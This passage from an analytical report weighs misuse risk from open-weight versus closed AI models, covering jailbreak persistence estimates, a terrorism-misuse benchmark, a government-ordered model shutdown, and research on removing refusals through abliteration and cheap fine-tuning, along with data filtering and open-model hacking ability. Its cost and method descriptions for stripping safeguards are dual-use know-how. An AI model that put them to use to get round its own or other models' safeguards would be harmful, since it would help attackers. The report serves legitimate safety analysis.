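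Righetti's estimates of how long attackers persist let us turn this into a rough value for q, the share of misuse that gets past closed safeguards. Suppose that nobody succeeds without AI, and that an unrestricted model gives an attacker some fixed chance of success after one month. If the safeguards add two months of work, only the third of attackers who persist for three months reach that chance, so q is about 0.33. If they add eleven months, only the 8% who persist for a year reach it, so q is about 0.08. The 10% used earlier therefore corresponds to safeguards that delay an attacker by most of a year.

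That is far more than seven hours. Novices are slower than experts, but bans and patches would probably have to account for much of the difference. If the search for a jailbreak led to 20 bans and each new account took three days to arrange, the bans alone would add two months. But if a working jailbreak circulates freely and doesn't trigger bans, the added time falls almost to zero and q approaches 1 until the developer fixes it.

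For this reason, the example developer keeps testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month, by restricting access if necessary. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because an attacker still needed time to use the model's help. A one-month response would be fast enough in that case, but far too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days or with only a few requests.

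The paper describes this as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The model covers novices with less than $30,000, so it doesn't apply to states or well-funded groups. Its arithmetic is still useful for showing which measurements are missing. Published tests report how long experts take to find a jailbreak, but the results above include almost nothing on how long a banned novice takes to return, which may matter more.

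The argument also depends on the safeguards staying in place for as long as the model is in use. The example supports this partly with a judgement that no one outside the developer is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. Theft of the weights would undermine that judgement, and a developer that has published the weights can't make it at all.

### What happens with a single question

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a benchmark of terrorist misuse, seems at first to contradict the idea that hosting matters. It covers 27 leading models, graded on almost 2,500 responses to requests based on real terrorist activity. The London nonprofit concluded that whether a model was open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Two models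 from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom, along with two open-weight models that third parties had stripped of their refusals.

Across all the models, 57% of responses were full refusals. Another 15% began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content, so counting these as refusals would make the models look safer than they are. About a third of responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms.

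When the testers changed the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to doing research, but kept the technical content the same, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Anyone can falsely claim to be a researcher, which is a good argument for programmes that verify such claims. The two models stripped of safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

These results are strong evidence that refusal training varies widely and that closed models don't always have good refusal training. They are weaker evidence about how closed and open models compare, because only four of the 27 models were closed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found equally wide variation among hosted services alone when it tested ten chatbots with requests a would-be violent attacker might make. A hosted service with few safeguards can be as compliant as a model stripped of them. ASIS International reports that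 in that test Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

The benchmark gave each model one question, in English, with no follow-up and no jailbreak. It covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the nonprofit's list. The organisation calls the results a floor, which is right for the models themselves, since a persistent user would get more help from them. The test also didn't allow for monitoring or account bans to take effect. It mostly measured how readily models answered, which depends largely on refusal training. Because that is the one protection open-weight models share with closed ones, it is not surprising that the two groups' results overlapped.

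On a well-run closed service, a person who rewords a forbidden request fifty times leaves a record of each attempt and may lose the account. Someone running an open-weight model privately faces neither risk. The benchmark's finding about open and closed models therefore holds for a casual user with a single question, but it doesn't show whether the same is true for someone prepared to spend months on an attack.

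### Taking a model away

Withdrawing a model is the most drastic control a developer has, and Anthropic had to use it three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

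Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody that night. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's less powerful models stayed available. With thorough identity checks, Anthropic might have been able to remove only the people the order named, instead of also cutting off many people the government had no wish to exclude.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic first described the result as a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It later added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work, because every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in that conclusion,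 but if it is right, the jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do, and the government withdrew a model over a failure that would score low on Anthropic's proposed severity scale.

During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the filter would also flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The government let a group of American organisations return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1, less than three weeks after the order.

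Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series with published weights, was among the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's comparison. The government could remove Fable 5 from use within hours by sending a letter to one company. A similar letter to Kimi's developer might have closed its hosted service, but would not have affected copies already running on other people's machines.

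## How cheaply safety training is removed from released weights

Downloaded copies of Kimi K2.7 still have whatever refusal training its developer, Moonshot AI, gave the model, so they may refuse to help with a weapon. The formula for dividing misuse risk doesn't account for these refusals and treats anyone who downloads comparable weights as having unrestricted help.

The argument that risk estimates should treat released weights as having no safeguards starts from the claim that refusal is a shallow learned behaviour, added to a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. If so, anyone who holds the weights can train or edit the behaviour away at very little cost compared with building the model. A serious attacker would then do that, or use a copy that somebody else has altered. The evidence that removal is cheap is strong, but it is less clear how much the altered model would help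 an attacker.

### How shallow refusal is

A language model gains most of its knowledge early in training. Refusal training comes later and mainly changes how the model responds to dangerous questions. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews several studies that support this. One found that a model trained with a common safety method kept its ability to produce toxic text and learned to bypass that ability. Another traced safety behaviour to about 3% of a model's weights.

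The best-known evidence comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights in 2024. As a model processes a request, its internal state is a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Refusal depended largely on a single direction in that space. When the researchers suppressed that direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they strengthened it, the models refused harmless ones. Editing the weights can suppress the direction permanently without any further training. This technique is called "abliteration", and many models with their refusals removed are labelled "abliterated".

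Several groups have since found that refusal involves more than one direction, and in very large models it seems to be spread over much more of the network. Young also cites evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model stripped of refusal might still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. But a behaviour with a complicated internal structure can still be easy to remove, so the removal experiments are a more direct test of how robust refusal is.

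### What removal has cost

In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed a commercial model's safety behaviour by fine-tuning it on ten examples, at a cost of at most a few dollars. The same year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 70B, then one of the larger open-weight models, on a single graphics card until it refused only about 1% of harmful requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) reports that this cost less than $200. It also describes an experiment in which Llama 2 was fine-tuned on 100 hand-picked examples for about an hour on a consumer graphics card, and then complied with nearly every unsafe request it had previously rejected.

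These models were far smaller than today's best open ones, and greater size might make removal impractical. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) tested this on 24 open-weight models, the largest of which was Kimi K2, with about a trillion weights. The researchers work for Cracken AI, which wanted a model for authorised hacking tests, so they tried to remove only the refusals about cybersecurity.

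After researchers altered Kimi K2, its refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7% on their own test questions. The model still refused all requests for explicit content and between 44% and 88% of requests in other areas. The effect was much weaker on questions from public test sets, where cybersecurity refusals fell from 88% to 51% and chemical and biological refusals fell from 100% to 88%. The altered model complied most readily with requests that resembled the examples used to alter it, so the 7% refusal rate overstates how compliant it had become in general.

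That limitation comes from trying to remove only some refusals, which an attacker has no reason to do. Hadetskyi and colleagues report that publicly available copies of Kimi K2 stripped of safety training refuse between 0% and 20% of requests across all the subjects they compared.

The whole study, covering all 24 models at several strengths of editing, took about 600 hours of computing on one high-end chip, or the equivalent on several. Assuming a rental price of $4 an hour, that is $2,400, compared with hundreds of millions of dollars to develop a leading model. This figure leaves out the researchers' time and expertise, but even a generous allowance for both would not change the comparison much. For the largest models, the hardware needed to run the edited models is a bigger obstacle than the cost of editing them. Kimi K2's weights alone take up more than a terabyte.

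### Models that resist

Some models in the study barely changed. Qwen3-14B's refusal rate fell by about one percentage point, compared with 39 for Qwen3-8B, from the same family, and two Mistral models were almost unaffected. The kind of safety training predicted these differences better than model size did, so a developer's choices may make removal harder. But Hadetskyi and colleagues point out that other tools can remove refusals from the models that barely changed, including Mistral-Large. Those tools remove refusals in every subject at once, which was a drawback for Cracken AI but would not be for someone planning an attack.

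The developer of a newer removal technique has claimed that older ones increasingly fail on recent models. Young tested this on five pairs of earlier and later models, using 972 harmful requests that had not been used to edit the models. After the older techniques, the later models' refusal rates were between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher than their predecessors'. After the newer technique, they were between 26 points lower and 34 points higher, so removal had become harder for some models and easier for others.

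The results also depended on which requests were tested. Google's Gemma 4 seemed to resist the older techniques better than Gemma 2, but only because of a set of requests for malicious code. On the public test sets, Gemma 2 did better. After Young accounted for variation between runs, only one pair, the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, showed a clear increase in resistance, and only to the older techniques. Each attempt was also limited to 100 trials. An attacker who got a poor result could keep going or switch methods, so these figures probably overstate how much refusal training protects against a persistent person.

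Casper, O'Brien and colleagues argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. On this view, developers can only hope to make removal too expensive or troublesome to be worthwhile. Raising the price from hundreds of dollars to millions could still be valuable, and researchers are working on training methods to do that, but ordinary refusal training makes removal nowhere near that expensive.

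### Finished copies

Most people who want a model without safety training can download one that someone else has already altered. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Other counts use different definitions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, inferred which models lacked safeguards from their descriptions, training data and relationships to other models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched for a long list of terms, while ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* used only five.

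| Count | Date | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public | 2024 | Abliterated models | About 600 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Models that appear to lack safeguards for any reason | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Uploads matching a broad list of terms, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
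| ThreatDown | July 2026 | Distinct models with one of five labels in their names | 6,644 |

The rows don't establish a trend because their counts aren't directly comparable. ThreatDown found 15,865 uploads before it merged duplicates, so its total would have been more than twice as high if it had counted as *Uncensored AI in the Wild* did. Lin and colleagues' total includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, which people have downloaded more than 19 million times. Mistral published that model without moderation, so nobody had to remove its safeguards. All the counts also rely at least partly on what uploaders write about their models.

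The supply has clearly grown. The number of abliterated models rose about tenfold in two years. ThreatDown counted 75 new models stripped of safety training in July 2025 and a peak of 822 in April 2026. ThreatDown sells security services and benefits from alarming findings, but it describes its search in enough detail for others to repeat it.

Most of these models are small. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the most common size was about 8 billion weights, and more than half of the uploads were in a format designed for home computers. Thousands of altered copies of weak models may add very little to the risk of mass death, and one good altered copy of the strongest open-weight model could add more than all of them. How quickly someone removes the safety training from a leading model is therefore more informative than the total number of altered models.

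Safety training can be removed soon after a model's weights are released. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) that a start-up called Abliteration launched a version of GLM-5.3 with safety training removed on August 31, the same month that Z.ai published the original. The company advertises the model for offensive hacking and security testing and says that it keeps the original's reasoning and programming abilities. The model still won't produce sexual material involving children or text about self-harm. Chris McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight.

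### How much skill a copy saves

Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests AI models for safety, told NPR that removing a model's safety training used to take a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory. Automated tools can now do it in as little as a few minutes, on a laptop costing about $400. That price must refer to small models, because such a laptop could not run a model as large as Kimi K2.

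A user with a finished copy only has to get it running, and can find help with that too. Lin and colleagues found experienced members of underground forums guiding newcomers through setting up alternatives to paid criminal chatbots. In April 2026, NCITE (2026), a counter-terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, let members of Congress try stripped models. Representative Andrew Garbarino asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and received an answer in under three seconds. The speed of the answer doesn't show that it was a good one, but the demonstration did show that an untrained person can use these models once somebody else has set them up.

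Copies modified to remove safety training don't always comply with unsafe requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified models and five originals on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied, fully or partly, with 80.0% of requests, and the originals with 19.2%. Modified models with 14 billion weights sometimes complied as often as those with 70 billion. The remaining 20% offers little reassurance, because a user can rephrase the request or download a more compliant model, like the two in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, which complied with most or all requests.

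Hosting sites could make the copies harder to find. Twenty accounts were responsible for nearly 86% of the downloads counted in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, and five for about 61%, so Hugging Face could cut casual use considerably by removing a few accounts. This would have much less effect on people determined to find a copy. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied on five other platforms as well, and the developer of one popular tool for removing safety training told NPR that he is preparing to keep the tool available if hosting sites take stripped models down.

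### What the model loses

Removing refusals can damage a model, and how much seems to depend on what researchers measure. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the damage is small. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The worst-affected model's score fell from 74.7% to 72.6%. The other five scores changed by less than one percentage point, and four of those rose. Hadetskyi and colleagues found similarly small changes across their 24 models, where the largest fall was 2.8 points.

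Models edited to remove safety training lose more ability on harder tests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four step-by-step reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and difficult reasoning puzzles. With two exceptions, the edited models did worse, typically by 5% to 30% of their original scores. A long technical project is probably more like these tests than like MMLU, since an error in one step can ruin the steps that follow. Young also found that the measure that removal tools commonly use to limit side effects did not reliably prevent a loss of ability.

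Removing safety training can also impair a model's judgement. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared market forecasts that edited Gemma and Qwen models and their originals made from the same evidence. The edited models bet on a rise 7 to 12 percentage points more often, and used fewer words expressing uncertainty when criticising their own forecasts. Financial forecasting is very different from laboratory work, but if the same bias appeared there, an overly optimistic adviser could waste months of an inexperienced attacker's time.

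These losses weaken the case for treating a stripped model as equal to the original, but they don't restore any safeguards. The stripped model behaves more like a slightly weaker one. An attacker might make up for the loss by waiting for the next open release, or avoid some of it by choosing a better stripped copy.

### Willing but no more knowledgeable

Removing a model's refusals leaves its capabilities roughly unchanged. In one study that Young cites, it raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but the model's score on a set of security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, programming models with their refusals removed complied with requests to insert security flaws into code, but their success rate depended on their size, and small models often failed.

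Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it new abilities or knowledge, which matters a great deal for biological risk. A model that couldn't troubleshoot a failed experiment still can't, and it still lacks any relevant material its developer kept out of the training data. Counts of compliant answers are therefore weak evidence about catastrophic misuse unless someone also checks whether the answers are correct and useful.

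Fine-tuning can teach a model new material as well as remove its refusals. An attacker with the right documents and some skill might restore part of what the developer left out of training. That takes more effort than downloading a copy someone else has already modified, and a novice might not be able to tell whether it had worked. This risk is one reason for developers to test deliberately harmful versions of a model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

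### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

The model that Qi and colleagues altered with ten examples was closed. They used a paid service that let customers fine-tune the model while the developer kept the weights, and Casper and colleagues note that several other teams have got past safeguards in the same way. One could reasonably conclude that cheap removal of safety training is a problem for both closed and open models.

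Unlike a developer that has released its weights, one that offers fine-tuning on a closed model can inspect the training examples, test the altered model before the customer uses it, keep its other safeguards running or stop offering fine-tuning. A developer that does none of this may be providing something close to a stripped model, so estimates of how often closed safeguards fail should consider fine-tuning services. In the formula, these services raise q, the share of misuse that gets past closed models' safeguards, but the developer can lower q again.

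### People who never try

Few people who use AI look for a model stripped of its safety training. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* counted 43.1 million downloads across 8,608 uploads of stripped models, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Downloads have since accelerated. In July 2026, ThreatDown counted more than 22 million over the previous 30 days. But one person can download a model many times, and neither count of stripped-model downloads shows how many people used one to cause harm.

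Criminals often prefer hosted AI services to models stripped of their safety training. ThreatDown found that several online services selling AI to criminals relied on mainstream models and cloud companies instead of building their own systems. If many offenders pay for hosted access when stripped models are free, convenience or quality must matter to them. The existence of a stripped model is therefore a poor guide to how many people will use it for everyday fraud.

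Catastrophic misuse is different because it depends on a few unusually persistent people, who in Righetti's estimate would spend at least a month trying to make a weapon. Finding and setting up a model stripped of its safety training might take them a day or a week, which would discourage very few of them. Some might not know that such models exist, or might fail to get one running, but those people would probably have failed at the laboratory work too.

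### What "unsafeguarded" should mean in an estimate

Analysts should assume that refusal training on released weights does almost nothing to stop a determined attacker. The same goes for stolen weights, since a thief can remove refusals as easily as anyone else. Analysts should separately estimate how capable the model is once its refusals are removed and who can afford to run it. A model without safeguards doesn't necessarily know everything an attacker needs, or work as well as a closed model that never refused in the first place.

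The earlier formula shows roughly how much these distinctions matter. In its starting case, with w at 0.5 and q at 0.1, the added risk was 0.47 percentage points a year. If removing a model's safety training destroys 30% of its value to an attacker, and anyone who can get past the closed safeguards uses a closed model instead, the added risk falls to 0.35 points. Assuming instead that refusal training on open weights blocks as much misuse as the hosted safeguards on closed models would reduce it to only 0.085 points.

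The 30% figure is a guess, taken from the worst typical loss on reasoning tests, and a lower test score doesn't translate directly into less help with a weapon. If an attack depends on one very hard step, a small loss of ability could make the model useless for that attack. A developer can find out before publishing the weights by removing the model's safety training and measuring how well it performs the dangerous tasks. This would cost a small fraction of what the developer spent on training.

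## Safeguards trained into the weights themselves

A developer may find that its model is too dangerous to publish once its refusals are removed. It could then keep the weights private, or try to build a model that stays fairly harmless even without refusals. The two main ways to try to build such a model are to filter dangerous material out of the training data and to train a finished model so that harmful fine-tuning is slow or damages the model.

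### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training is the more convenient option because a developer can apply it to a model it already has. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks achieve little. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarises later tests by two other groups, in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the models' writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

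Another method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal processing while harmless text leaves it unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues found that it worked well when they only asked the model questions. But fine-tuning the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly removed the protection. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could therefore undo the safeguard without meaning to.

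The articles can hardly have taught the model much about biological weapons, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Protections added after training generally seem to suppress what a model knows without erasing it. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights once after a small batch of examples. AISI gives an even lower figure of dozens of examples and a few minutes.

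### Leaving the knowledge out

If suppressed knowledge comes back so easily, it makes sense to try not teaching it to the model at all. O'Brien and colleagues at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data with most of the biology text that could help with weapons removed.

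To build the filter, the researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. More than 90% of documents had fewer and were kept. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training data and 9% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end. A milder version sent flagged documents from the final set to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

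The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a harder format in which the model could not compare the choices. In the harder format, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

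The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models learned some of it, but their knowledge stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best protections added after training.

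A University of Oxford press release quoted Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. That overstates the result, because the scores did rise, and nobody knows what effect another 100,000 steps would have had.

More training steps would not cost much. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or less than $150 at a rental price of $4 an hour. Ten times as much training would still cost less than $1,500. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be the bigger obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble a suitable dataset. This is an informed guess, since they acknowledge that nobody has properly studied how much effort goes into such a dataset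 or how well a model learns from it.

The same researchers also tried teaching models false biology, using documents that another AI model had rewritten to include errors. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the sensitive questions. The researchers suspect that the fake documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess the answers better.

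### Supplying the missing knowledge

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models could read the abstract and answer well, although they had never learned the material. Circuit breaking was a more effective safeguard in this test, because it disrupted the model's handling of the subject even when the prompt contained the answer.

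| What the testers did | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asked questions in the harder format | Scores close to guessing | Low scores, though slightly higher |
| Fine-tuned on harmless text | No change | Protection quickly wore off |
| Fine-tuned on sensitive biology | Scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's | Gave way much sooner |
| Put the answer in the prompt | Model used it | Model mostly failed to use it |
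| Fine-tuned, then put the answer in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

The two methods have different weaknesses, so the researchers also combined them. The combination resisted some attacks better, but it still failed when they fine-tuned the model and then gave it the answer.

In 2025, O'Brien and his coauthors thought this weakness might not matter much, because an attacker who could find the right passage could read it without a model's help. O'Brien (2026) has since changed his mind. Although he already knew how to program, he gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Someone with a stack of virology papers might likewise benefit from a model that could read them all, connect them and explain why an experiment had failed. He now worries that the 2025 paper was too optimistic, and expects aggressive filtering to work only for a time as models improve.

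His new position is consistent with the original results. Filtering still makes it harder for a model to memorise dangerous facts, but memorised facts are a smaller part of what a capable model offers. This also weakens the evidence, because WMDP-Bio mostly tests facts. The risk estimates discussed earlier depend on whether AI can guide a novice through months of laboratory work, and a model that scores badly on WMDP-Bio might still do that well if it had the right papers.

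A reader of O'Brien's posts raised a different objection, that a clever enough model could work out the missing knowledge from the general science it still has. The reader conceded that models were bad at this kind of invention at the time, but models have since become much better at original research. Much of biology, though, consists of experimental results that nobody could deduce from first principles, so filtering should stay effective longer in biology than in a field where a model can reason its way to the answer.

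### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Filtering training data has had mixed results. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that it can remove knowledge of a whole scientific or engineering field, but works poorly for niche scientific topics and for simple tendencies such as toxic language. Anthropic reported reducing harmful capabilities while keeping useful ones, but OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. It is hard to know why, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it.

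O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for part of the pattern. Technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents can leave a gap in the model's knowledge. Toxic language requires no precise knowledge, and a model can learn it from almost anywhere.

Hacking skill is also technical, but it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A programmer who understands how software handles memory can use that knowledge to fix a flaw or to exploit it. A developer that removed everything useful to a hacker would probably ruin the model for programming, which is one of the main reasons people want it.

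The Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried a narrower filter on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The company had noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during the later stages of training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot traced the increase to security material in its general data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both but kept general programming.

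Moonshot then compared how well the model and a similar version trained without these removals could find and exploit flaws in a controlled environment. The filtered version solved 81.0% of the tasks and the unfiltered one 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Filtering doubled the failure rate, but the filtered model still beat its predecessor. The 81% matters more than the reduction for judging what attackers can do with published weights.

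This was only a partial test of filtering, though. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the filtering probably began after the model had learned most of what it knows. Filtering earlier might have worked better, but it would have required retraining a model with about 3 trillion weights from scratch. The released model also keeps its general programming skill, so anyone who wanted to retrain it for hacking would have a strong base.

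Filtering out dangerous biology text may also work less well on larger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Bigger models tend to learn more from each example, so they might learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, along with how to filter text in many languages. The success with small models is good evidence that filtering can work, but not that the same filter would be enough for the larger models that matter most.

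### How the UK institute ranks the options

In 2025, AISI's safeguards team listed audits with full model access, along with filtering, among the most important techniques for open-weight models. Full access lets auditors fine-tune the model for harmful purposes before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Filtering reduces the danger, and an audit can show whether the reduction is large enough. Without an audit, a developer might mistake a low score on a test of factual knowledge for lasting protection.

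The team was less confident in tamper-resistant training because current versions are so easy to undo, but it considered it an important area for research. The team also saw some value in marking weights so that investigators can trace a model to its source. A determined person could get around the marks, and tracing mainly helps after something has gone wrong.

O'Brien now urges open-weight developers to invest immediately in tamper-resistant techniques. This is compatible with AISI's judgement, since filtering can be the best available method and still be inadequate. He wants methods that stop a model from learning the dangerous material and from reasoning about it when a user supplies it. He thinks this will take new science, because scaling up today's techniques probably won't be enough.

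### Partial protection in a risk estimate

The earlier formula assumes full help from comparable open weights, so it overstates the risk from people who can't restore the knowledge that filtering removes. Suppose every comparable open model has been strongly filtered, a fifth of would-be attackers can restore the missing knowledge, and the rest get no useful help from the weights. People who can get past closed safeguards still use closed models. In the starting case, the added risk then falls from 0.47 percentage points a year to about 0.16. If those who can't restore the knowledge still get half the help, it falls only to about 0.31.

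These shares are invented, but there is some reason to think filtering would help against people without a biology doctorate, the attackers who contribute most to the added risk in Righetti's estimate. They would have more trouble finding the right papers and telling whether a retrained model was giving them correct advice. An AI agent that finds and reads the papers would remove much of this benefit.

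The share of attackers who can restore the knowledge could also jump. One skilled person could retrain a filtered model and post the result, just as hobbyists post copies with the refusals removed. Far fewer people would do this, because it would cost more and carry greater legal risk, but one good copy might be enough for everyone else. A single unfiltered model of similar ability would have the same effect, because attackers would download that one instead. In either case the added risk would return to 0.47 points.

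Filtering also keeps working after a model is stolen, unlike account bans or monitoring. In the earlier example, a stolen copy that spread to everyone added about 0.23 points. If the developer had filtered the model and only a fifth of would-be attackers could restore the knowledge, the theft would have added about 0.05 points.

Closed developers have less incentive to filter training data, because they have other safeguards and some of their customers need the knowledge for legitimate research. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these developers could still filter, but keep the sensitive material in a separate database that the model consults only when working for trusted users. Someone who stole the weights but not the database would get a less dangerous model. This would hinder a novice who later downloaded the stolen copy much more than a state weapons programme, whose own virologists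 could supply the missing knowledge.

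## How far open weights trail closed models, and what the delay is worth

Filtering limits what people can get from weights they already have, but the available weights may also be too weak to help much. As long as the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, anyone who wants the extra capability has to either use a hosted service with its safeguards or steal the weights. The lag between closed and open models therefore determines how long hosted safeguards can protect against a particular kind of misuse.

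### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as an open model and counting the months between their releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a general index of AI ability and found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was not close to the best closed model despite the short lag.

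This method tends to give the shortest delays, because any ability that a new open model just misses is not openly available until the next open model comes out. It also usually leaves out unreleased models.

The estimated lag can vary widely with the choice of test. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, though some of the difference may come from faults at the companies that host open models for private testing. Lambert (2026) objects in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number doesn't show which abilities open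 models have caught up on.

### The UK study of hacking ability

In July 2026, AISI compared two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on hacking. The first test had 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Eighteen required only a technical background, while eight required more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models from four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, from five months earlier.

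The second test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, starting after the attacker had got in. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even at release. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more on this test than the four to seven months AISI reports overall.

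AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan. In his newsletter *Import AI 465*, Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, takes the longer lag as a sign that open models generalise less well than their scores on short tasks suggest.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would soon make the same jump.

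The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other companies, so real costs may differ. Low prices partly make up for lower ability, because an attacker can afford many more attempts.

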